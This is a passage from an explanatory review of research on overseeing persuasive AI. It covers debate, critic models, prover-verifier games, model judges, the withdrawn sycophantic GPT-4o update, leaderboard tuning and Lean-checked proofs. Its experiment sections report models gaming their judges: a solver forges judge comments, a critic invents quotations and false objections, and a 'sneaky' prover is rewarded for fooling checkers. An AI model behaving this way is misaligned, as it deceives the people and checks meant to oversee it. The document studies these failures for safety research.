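The contrast between the debate and adviser groups is uncertain. The debate group had 92 people and the adviser group had 80, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance. The debate group also happened to start well below 50%, so its score would have risen if people who were unsure had simply guessed again. A third group read debates and then discussed them with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the reading alone. That rise could also be chance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made, but it makes a real benefit more likely.

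Discussing the debate added no benefit, as the group that did so was 62.2% accurate afterwards. Combining separate verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues sorted the participants into groups and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

Participants' confidence was also a sign of accuracy. Among those who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all participants. If a developer trained a model only on verdicts that judges felt sure of, the training would favour arguments that make judges feel sure, and confidence might stop being a good sign of accuracy.

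Claude was told to defend its side, but nobody had trained Claude or selected its arguments to persuade these judges, and the researchers did not tell it what the judges believed. The experiments show that an opponent helps people resist ordinary one-sided advocacy, but not how long that help would last if a model learned from thousands of verdicts which false arguments survive a rebuttal.

The single adviser is also an artificially weak alternative to debate because, as Elasky and colleagues point out, researchers make it defend answers it may be able to recognise as false. A model that chooses its own answer will often be right, so debate can't improve on it as much.

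### Critics that look for mistakes

A judge who only needs somebody to point out mistakes may not need a full debate. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to comment on faults in code written by other models. The critics found more bugs than human contractors paid to review code. For code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases.

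The second figure is weaker evidence because McAleese and colleagues trained the critics with RLHF, which rewards human approval. Preference is another form of approval, and people can prefer a critique because it sounds thorough. The bug counts depend less on style. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless". Most of those tasks did not involve code, so the skill carried over to material the critics had not trained on.

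The main drawback is that critics also report bugs that do not exist. Teams of a human contractor and a critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone but made fewer false reports, so the contractors evidently caught some of the critic's errors. Reviewers may miss other false reports, which McAleese and colleagues warn could lead them into mistakes they would not otherwise make.

Invented faults matter most when real ones are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programs contain a bug, and that a critic reports 80 of those bugs but also invents a bug in 20% of the sound programs. Of its 260 reports, 180 (69%) are false. A reviewer who trusts every report will reject more good programs than bad ones. A reviewer who checks each report has 260 specific claims to test, which is much easier than reading 1,000 programs in full.

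AI answers may also become harder to criticise as models improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. The study also found that larger models write better critiques but produce answers that are harder to criticise. Whether AI critics can still find the flaws in larger models' answers depends on which effect is stronger.

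The errors in McAleese's experiment came from already trained models, so some may have persisted because unaided raters missed them during training. Those models had not been trained against raters who also had the critic. If a developer used the assisted verdicts to reward the next model, training would favour bugs that both the reviewer and the critic miss.

### Training for checkable answers

Another approach is to make the answers easier to check without changing the judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check. They call the writer a prover and the checker a verifier, and use "legibility" to mean how clear and easy to check the reasoning is.

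The method needs problems whose right answers the researchers already know, and it repeats the same steps:

1. The small verifier learns to predict whether a given solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on the provers' new solutions, including those that fooled it.

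The verifier learns to correct the weaknesses that the sneaky prover exposes, so the helpful prover has less to gain from unclear or incorrect work. A fixed verifier would keep its weaknesses, and the provers could find them. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

Kirchner and colleagues also had people judge the solutions under time limits. As the models' training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The improvement with the helpful prover suggests that a small model can stand in for a person with limited time when the aim is to make solutions clear.

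The second result is direct evidence that optimisation can outpace human checking. The sneaky prover was trained to fool a program, without any human verdicts, yet its wrong solutions also became harder for people to judge. The verifier improved through training at the same time, but the human judges had no such training. Unlike in unintended sophistry, the researchers rewarded the sneaky prover for being wrong.

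A developer would release only the helpful prover, so the sneaky one does no harm in itself. Step 2 is the difficulty because someone must know which solutions are correct. For questions without known answers, the developer has to hope that habits of clear reasoning learned on easier problems carry over. If the developer instead rewards the model whenever the verifier accepts, the reward doesn't distinguish the helpful prover from the sneaky one.

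Training for checkable answers can also reduce accuracy. A prover that must satisfy a small verifier gets no reward for a correct solution that the verifier cannot follow. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues found a similar loss with a cruder method, in which they told a model to set out its mathematics in short numbered steps while it trained against a weaker judge. Its accuracy peaked below that of a model without this instruction and then fell quickly, so an orderly layout evidently does not make a judge hard to fool. The researchers suspect that the format took up capacity the model would otherwise have used for the mathematics.

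### Models in place of human judges

Developers also use language models as judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) examined what happens when such a judge has no help and does not learn. The study trained two small models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on school mathematics problems. Their reward came from a judge that saw each problem and solution but not the right answer.

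The judges accepted more answers, but the models hardly improved. In 12 combinations of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. These results are for the smaller model:

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after training | Answers that were correct, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 62% to 100% | 33% to 2% |
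| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |

When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model improved by 5.4 points. The smaller model still showed no clear gain, so the judges alone don't explain its lack of progress.

Stronger judges were harder to fool but still failed often. Under a stricter standard that Wang set before training, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 16% to 22% of wrong answers at the start and about half later on. It accepted one answer that added up the pictures drawn by three children as 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. A person could spot that mistake in seconds, so arguments optimised against a model judge don't necessarily fool people, although Kirchner's experiment shows that they sometimes do.

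*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that stronger model judges are less biased. For example, padding an answer with harmless extra words swayed a small judge far more than the stronger ones, though it still had some effect on them. Adding copies of the same judge helped very little because they made the same mistakes. One small model chose correctly 46.3% of the time, and a panel of five copies 48.2%. Mixing models from different companies did not make the errors independent either.

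Carro and colleagues had panels of models discuss the debates after instructing some members to hold a true belief about the subject and others a false one. When they required three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree, discussion lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Members in the minority tended to give in, and those who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong. But in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. So variety among judges may help when they exchange reasons, even if it does little for a simple vote.

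### Whether models are vigilant

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models take an adviser's motives into account. Six recent models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best offer among real listings that included a scam, or pick the one code change that safely repaired a program. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent them suggestions, with instructions either to help or to mislead.

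The models succeeded on about 71% of the tasks without advice, 91% with honest advice and 31% with misleading advice. Models that did well alone were not reliably better at resisting misleading advice. There were few tasks (four sets of websites and ten tasks of each other kind), but every model did worse when GPT-5 misled it.

When asked, the models could usually tell good advice from bad. Robinson and colleagues had them rate the suggested action from −1 (would defeat the purpose of the task) to 1 (would serve it perfectly). Honest suggestions averaged 0.54 and misleading ones −0.47. The models apparently had the knowledge needed for content vigilance but often did not use it before acting. Robinson and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have taught models to trust whoever is talking to them, though they did not test this explanation.

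They then built what they call a vigilance harness. One copy of the model works out what action the adviser is recommending. A second copy rates that action without reading the adviser's message, and a third chooses an action without any advice. If the advised and unadvised actions differ, the system takes the advice only when

λ > τ,

where λ is its current estimate of how useful the adviser is and τ is its estimate of how well the model does alone. After each suggestion with rating v, the system updates its trust by

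new λ = λ + ½|v|(P − λ),

where P is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that the adviser is helpful.

Suppose λ starts at 0.5 and τ is 0.7. A typical misleading suggestion, rated −0.47, lowers λ to 0.44, and a typical honest one, rated 0.54, raises it only to 0.57. The system ignores the adviser in both cases. It would follow a first suggestion only if its rating were above about 0.9.

This helps to explain why the harness raised success under misleading advice by 36 points but lowered it under honest advice by 17. A simple warning that the suggestions might be manipulative lowered success under honest advice by a similar amount, but raised it under misleading advice by only half as much. Ignoring most advice is reasonable for a model that can do the task alone, but it is less useful for a judge who can't work out the answer without help.

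One useful idea in the harness is to assess a proposal without reading the persuasive message that came with it. That works when the proposal is an action, such as buying a particular car. An argument is harder to separate from its wording, because the judge has to read the reasons to assess them. GPT-5 also had no training against these models, so a persuader that learned from its failures might do more damage.

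### When a critic helps a model judge

Debate helps some model judges and may harm others. After reading the debates in Carro and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% when it had no instructions about what to believe. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation. In their experiments, one model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second model said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge, who could see the whole problem, decided whether the solution was right. They compared this with a version in which the first model defended its solution and no other model criticised it.

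The critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly because judges endorsed wrong solutions less often (their false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points). The judges did not reject noticeably more correct solutions. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked the solution much less often after a critic had given an opinion, and summarised that opinion as if it were testimony. In the terms used for human listeners, it had replaced content vigilance with trust in a source. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that help can reduce a judge's own checking.

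A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. But the critics and solvers followed instructions and were not trained against the judge, so rebuttals might become useful once a critic has learned to mislead.

### Training both sides against the judge

Kenton and colleagues did train both sides. Alice, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems. Bob was the same model, instructed to criticise them. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and decided whether Alice's final answer was right. It gave eight verdicts each time, and if six favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

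Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She began to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge copied her steps and accepted claims she had not justified. Its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as they had been at the start, for much longer.

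| Source of Alice's reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

Bob's criticism closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on the right answers. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy begins to fall, so she doesn't know when to stop training.

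Part of this stability may come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in debate to keep the training stable, and only half of each batch taught Alice to solve problems. She had therefore been under less pressure to exploit the judge after the same number of steps. But slower learning alone would not explain the higher peak. In another experiment, with a deliberately weakened judge, letting Alice reply to Bob kept both the verdicts and her accuracy higher than letting Bob have the last word. Because this experiment compared two forms of debate, it is better evidence that the exchange itself helps.

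Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs his critiques grew longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured wordy objections. The researchers had to limit his critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also kept him from fully explaining subtle mistakes. They think that without such limits, training by debate will usually teach models to exploit the judge.

Even short critiques became less honest as training went on. Bob's usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and he often did so at first but rarely by the end. Against the weakened judge, he routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. He put his claims in bold type and capital letters, and the judge often believed him.

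Alice's accuracy could still improve, probably because her training depends on which of her solutions does better. Even if Bob attacks every solution, training still favours correct ones as long as they survive a little more often. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern, in which solutions became more accurate while the critic deceived the judge with baseless objections. A developer who wants a better problem-solver might accept this, but the critique would be unreliable for anyone who wants to learn what is wrong with a solution.

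Another of their experiments shows how hard it can be to make a judge accept the truth. The researchers used the known answers to train Bob alone. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately as right or wrong when that was his task, but he improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the right verdict. So the hope behind the theory, that lies are harder to defend than to refute, may fail because the judge does not respond to a good refutation, even when the critic knows where the mistake is.

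Arcadia Alignment approached the same question without training. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each side submitted its most successful attempt. On a set of programming problems, selecting the solutions that a weak judge preferred lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. On visual puzzles, however, selecting by a weak judge's preferences raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

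In Arcadia's experiments, choosing the most effective critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy, and an ordinary critic seemed to be enough. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that did not train alongside Alice failed to improve on the judge alone. The amount of optimisation may explain the disagreement. Arcadia's solver could only choose among answers it already wrote fairly often, while Alice had a long training run in which to learn what a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia's results also come from a few dozen problems, and the researchers say they could have missed a small benefit.

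An honest critic's job is easiest in mathematics, because a wrong solution contains a definite mistake to point to. Kenton and colleagues expect model judges to have much more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones in subjects without clear right answers.

Their judges were also all models. People would probably notice a solution that contained a forged verdict in its own favour, but Wen and colleagues' human evaluators accepted invented quotations much like Bob's. The closest test on people is still the one of Kirchner's sneaky prover, which had trained only against a program.

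## What released systems show

Experimenters usually choose questions whose answers they know, but companies that release AI systems often have to rely on what users and testers tell them. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how well this worked for an update to ChatGPT, a public leaderboard and a very large collection of mathematical proofs.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI gave its own account of what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

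OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in the weights on the reward signals can make training start to favour flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and users' ratings for the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal counts for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

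OpenAI's standard tests, which covered mathematics, coding and chat among other things, generally showed good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the update with those of other users. Those who tried the update liked it. However, the A/B test relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which measured much the same kind of approval as the new training signal, so it was poorly suited to revealing a fault in that signal.

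The warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release. Some said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway because its numbers were favourable. It later called this decision "the wrong call" and promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good.

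User feedback also helped OpenAI discover the problem over the following weekend. People may like one flattering reply and still object when they notice the pattern. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People could easily recognise the flattery, so the case doesn't show persuasion that nobody could explain.

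The episode is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and did not report a version trained without the thumbs-up data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The earlier experiments isolate the effect of user feedback better, although their users were simulated.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

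In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by visitors' votes. The score put Maverick second, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model that people could download. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to suit human preferences. They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version often wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. When they added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

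The gap shows how much a developer can gain by tuning a model for votes, but it doesn't show that voters were deceived. They may have liked a friendlier manner for its own sake, and the two versions may have differed in other ways.

Some of a high score can also come from choosing the best of many entries. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the Arena before the Llama 4 release. The Arena's operators disputed some of the paper's findings. If 27 equally good models had scores with random errors of 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest scorer would on average look about 20 points better than it is, even if nobody tuned anything.

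The Arena had already tried to separate style from substance. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added style to the Bradley–Terry formula that turns votes into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + β(s_A − s_B)))].

Here r is a model's score and s measures a feature of its answer, such as its length or the number of headings, lists and words in bold. The number β measures how much that feature influences voters. The calculation estimates r and β together, then ranks the models by r alone. Length mattered far more than the other features. When style was taken into account, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

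The experimental Maverick dropped only from second to fifth under this method, so length and formatting explain little of its lead over the downloadable version. The rest may come from tone, which the formula did not measure, or from better answers. The method can also overcorrect, because a longer answer sometimes contains more useful information. Even the adjusted rankings don't show whether the answers were true, because a visitor who doesn't know the answer to her own question can vote for a confident mistake, and her vote counts the same as any other.

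### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check an argument without relying on anyone's approval by writing it in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The author states the theorem in exact terms and supplies every step, and a program tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and results already proved. The program rejects the proof if any step is invalid.

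On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

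About 156 of the main results (42%) came with a complete Lean proof. Readers had to judge the other roughly 216 from the text. OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors, and the first errors were found almost immediately.

Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. The withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* by the blogger thezvi (2026). Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos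 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

Errors can spread between manuscripts in the same release because they rely on one another. One 62-page paper contains a proposed proof that would settle a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof depends on two other new results from the release that no one had confirmed. A specialist could find no mistake in the 62 pages and still accept a false conclusion because one of those results was wrong.

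Human review has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant, of which only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

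Some of the papers were also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Rejecting a proof for that reason would keep it out if it were wrong, but it might be correct. The same mathematician asked ChatGPT about one of the most prominent results and was told it was "a serious hallucination". Without an independent check, nobody could tell whether ChatGPT's objection was sound.

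### Reading nine lines instead of 199 pages

The most celebrated result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is the unproven claim that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line where the real part is exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had never excluded these zeros from a whole strip on either side of that line. The OpenAI manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8.

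The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that stating the theorem takes only nine lines of Lean and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library. An outsider has repeated the computer check. A mathematician can therefore check the result by reading the nine lines, making sure they express the right claim, and running the program, without having to understand the proof or trust the AI that wrote it.

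Lean checks every step of a proof, however many there are, so an author gains nothing by hiding a flaw among them. This directly addresses the obfuscated arguments that worried debate theorists.

A later case closely resembles Christiano's "inscrutable argument about physics". On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The proof concerned the first half of a famous problem, which asks whether the theory has a sound mathematical foundation. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists convened by OpenAI declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, addressed the right problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. A separate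 program had tested the proof's logic, so the physicists were not simply deferring to the AI when they accepted an argument they couldn't fully follow.

Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author says it means. For example, a careless definition may describe objects that don't exist, which makes any claim about them trivially true. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. If a developer trained a model only to produce proofs that Lean accepts, the model might learn to exploit faulty statements, so people would still have to read the statements carefully.

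A correct formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even if the theorem is true, the Lean check did not verify the written argument.

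In his blog post *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects more broadly that solving open problems, though it earns mathematicians credit, is a proxy for what matters, which is new understanding. Lean can confirm that a problem has been solved, but someone still has to work out why the solution works and explain it to others.

Formal checking is becoming easier. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and only 17 more to write and check it in Lean. In August, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten other old problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete Lean proofs.

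Most persuasive arguments can't benefit from this. Suppose an AI argues that a city should relax its planning rules because this would lower rents. Lean could check that the conclusion follows from stated assumptions about builders, tenants and interest rates, but not that the assumptions are true or that the AI has left nothing important out. Nor could Lean detect the fabricated statistics in the open-access argument, because they were premises. A judge can look up a particular figure, but no program can test the whole case the way Lean tests a proof.

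### What companies chose to publish

A company that reports its own successes also decides which attempts the public sees. Sutherland wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model had failed to solve. Such a list would help readers judge the results that have no Lean proof. If the model had written a faulty proof for each of roughly 3,600 unsolved problems, and OpenAI's checks had missed 1% of those proofs, about 36 of the 372 published results, or nearly one in ten, would be wrong.

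Claims about how the model found its proofs are even harder to verify. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

An earlier mistake shows why outside checks matter. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, corrected the claim. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The announcement was wrong about where the solutions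 came from, even if the solutions themselves were sound.

### How developers have tested persuasion

Developers have also directly measured how persuasive their models are. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the original model's safety report, OpenAI compared political articles and chatbot conversations by GPT-4o with articles by professional writers. The AI was not more persuasive overall, but it was in three of 12 comparisons. In a separate test of its voice, conversations with the AI shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person, and the AI's effect had almost disappeared a week later.

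The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) describes a test using posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. Graders rated the persuasiveness of replies written by people and by the model, and the model scored higher than roughly 80% to 90% of the human replies. The test did not measure whether the replies changed the minds of the people who wrote the posts.

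Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measured how arguments changed people's minds in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024). Participants rated their agreement with a claim, read an argument for it and rated it again. In one condition the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence, and those arguments were the most persuasive on average. Hackenburg and colleagues later found no such advantage in conversations about British politics.

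Companies have since disagreed about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the categories that its Preparedness Framework tracks for severe harm, and said it would address persuasion through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a warning level for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

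These tests and thresholds focus on how much a model can influence people. Developers usually measure accuracy separately, with factual questions. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that it used its tests for false claims and deception mainly to track progress, not to decide whether to release a model.

A developer who tests accuracy and persuasiveness separately can miss the problem, because a model that answers factual questions well may become less accurate when it tries to persuade. In the British trials, for example, the newer GPT-4o became less accurate when it was told to persuade with facts. To notice this, a developer would have to record changes of opinion and check the claims in the same conversations.

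### Errors that passed unnoticed

OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o, the Arena's operators compared two versions of Maverick, and somebody found the sign error. Accounts like these leave out cases in which nobody noticed anything, so they can't show how often human checking fails.

A systematic search can find some of the missing cases. Retraction Watch reports that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues used AI to audit nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for invented references. They found that about one in 2,828 papers from 2023 had at least one, compared with one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. The increase coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, though the audit doesn't establish who or what invented each reference.

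Most of these papers had presumably been through editors and reviewers, who could have caught the invented references by looking them up. The audit could find these references because a program can check whether a paper exists. It would not have counted real papers cited for claims they don't support. Such citations are harder to detect and may be more persuasive.

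## Philosophical arguments: what to believe when arguments have been optimised

Anyone can expose an invented reference by looking for the paper, but nobody can check in the same way whether it is wrong to eat meat, or how much people should sacrifice for future generations. A developer who wants to know whether an AI has argued well about these questions can only ask people to judge its arguments. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that the bigger dangers may remain after developers have solved alignment in a narrow sense, because people may still not be "philosophically competent" enough to cope with persuasive AI.

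### Training on philosophers' ratings

An obvious way to make an AI better at moral philosophy is to have it write arguments, ask professional philosophers to rate them, and reward the ones they rate highly. This trains the AI to convince philosophers. They know the standard objections, so they would be harder to fool than an evaluator with three minutes. But Wen and colleagues could count the wrong answers their evaluators accepted, and nobody has a list of right answers in ethics, so a rise in approval looks the same whether the arguments have become sounder or only more convincing. Philosophers also disagree with one another, so if 60% of the raters favour one moral theory, the AI may be able to raise its average rating by defending that theory, whether or not it is true.

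Optimised philosophical arguments could do harm even if the AI had no hidden aims. People who wanted to do the right thing might commit to mistaken principles because the arguments for them were so convincing, and might never see a failure that revealed the mistake.

Formal proof helps only a little. A proof in Lean could show that several attractive moral principles contradict one another, but not which to give up, and philosophers often disagree about that.

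Another proposed remedy is to penalise an AI for arguing convincingly for conclusions that can be disproved. The developer would train on human approval as usual, but reverse the reward whenever people approved of such an argument. This is meant to make the AI persuasive only when it is right, even on questions that nobody can settle. Trained behaviour does sometimes spread in this way, since models trained to behave badly in one narrow area can start to behave badly in others.

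An invented example shows the difficulty. A convincing argument earns one point and an unconvincing one earns nothing. People can disprove 10% of the false conclusions that the AI defends, and it loses c points whenever it has convinced them of one of these. A convincing argument for a false conclusion then earns, on average,

0.9 − 0.1c.

The penalty has to exceed nine points to deter the AI from misleading people. If the AI can tell which conclusions people could disprove, no penalty is large enough, because it can be careful about those and mislead people about the rest. Mathematical questions, for example, are easy to distinguish from ethical ones. Training might therefore produce an AI with an excellent record on every question people can check, which would make people more inclined to believe it on questions they can't.

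### No agreed standard

In 2019, Christiano borrowed Wei Dai's contrast between persuading people and helping them find the truth. Dai thinks the underlying problem is that philosophers have no agreed account of what makes a philosophical argument good. Mathematicians and scientists disagree much less about what counts as correct reasoning in their subjects. If philosophers had a similar standard, an AI could use it to help people notice their own errors and resist arguments that exploit them. Dai would pause AI development, presumably for decades, while people looked for such a standard.

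Critics doubt that this would end the disagreement. Many people would judge a proposed standard by whether it condemned beliefs they already held, and might be persuaded only by tactics that would work equally well for any conclusion. There may also be no good standard. Wei Dai accepts this possibility but thinks it would be strange, because it would mean that in most of philosophy no amount of thought could show whether an argument was any good. He notes that many people call morality subjective, but hardly anyone says this claim is itself subjective. He also suggests that people might accept a standard before anyone had worked out which of their beliefs it undermined.

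Even so, the search for a standard runs into the problem it is supposed to solve, because any proposed standard has to be defended with philosophical arguments. If an AI writes those arguments, people have to judge them without the standard.

### When being convinced stops counting as evidence

Optimised arguments could leave people with false beliefs. Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, argues that they could also deprive people of good grounds for true ones. The philosopher Robin McKenna sets out the reasoning in a commentary, *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* (2026). In outline, it goes as follows:

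1. People can tell when an argument has persuaded them, so developers can train AI to persuade, and it will become far better at this than any human.
2. People often lack the knowledge or ability to tell whether a conclusion is true, so developers will find it harder to train AI to be truthful.
3. AI will therefore produce many persuasive arguments that have false conclusions or give no good reason to believe them. Deller calls such arguments infelicitous.
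4. Once these make up a large share of the persuasive arguments that people meet, persuasiveness is no longer a good sign that an argument is sound.
5. Someone who believes a claim because an argument persuaded her then no longer has good grounds for it, even if the argument was sound and the claim is true.

Philosophers call the loss in step 5 undercutting defeat. Suppose you think you have a fever because a thermometer reads 39°C, and then learn that this thermometer reads 39°C for everybody. The reading no longer gives you a reason to think you have a fever, though you may still have one. If a working thermometer then read 37°C, you would have evidence against the fever itself, which is called rebutting defeat. Deller thinks that being convinced will become like a reading from the faulty thermometer, not that AI will give people evidence against their beliefs.

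His own comparison is with diamonds. Jewellers could identify a diamond by how well it conducted heat, until manufacturers began mass-producing moissanite in the 1990s. Moissanite passes the same test, so passing it no longer showed that a stone was a diamond, even when it was one.

Suppose a reader meets 100 persuasive arguments, of which 80 are sound (these numbers are invented). If she knows nothing else about them, she should be 80% confident in each. AI then adds 900 equally persuasive arguments, of which 360 are sound. Now only 440 of the 1,000 are sound, so her confidence in each should fall to 44%, including the 80 sound ones she would have met without AI.

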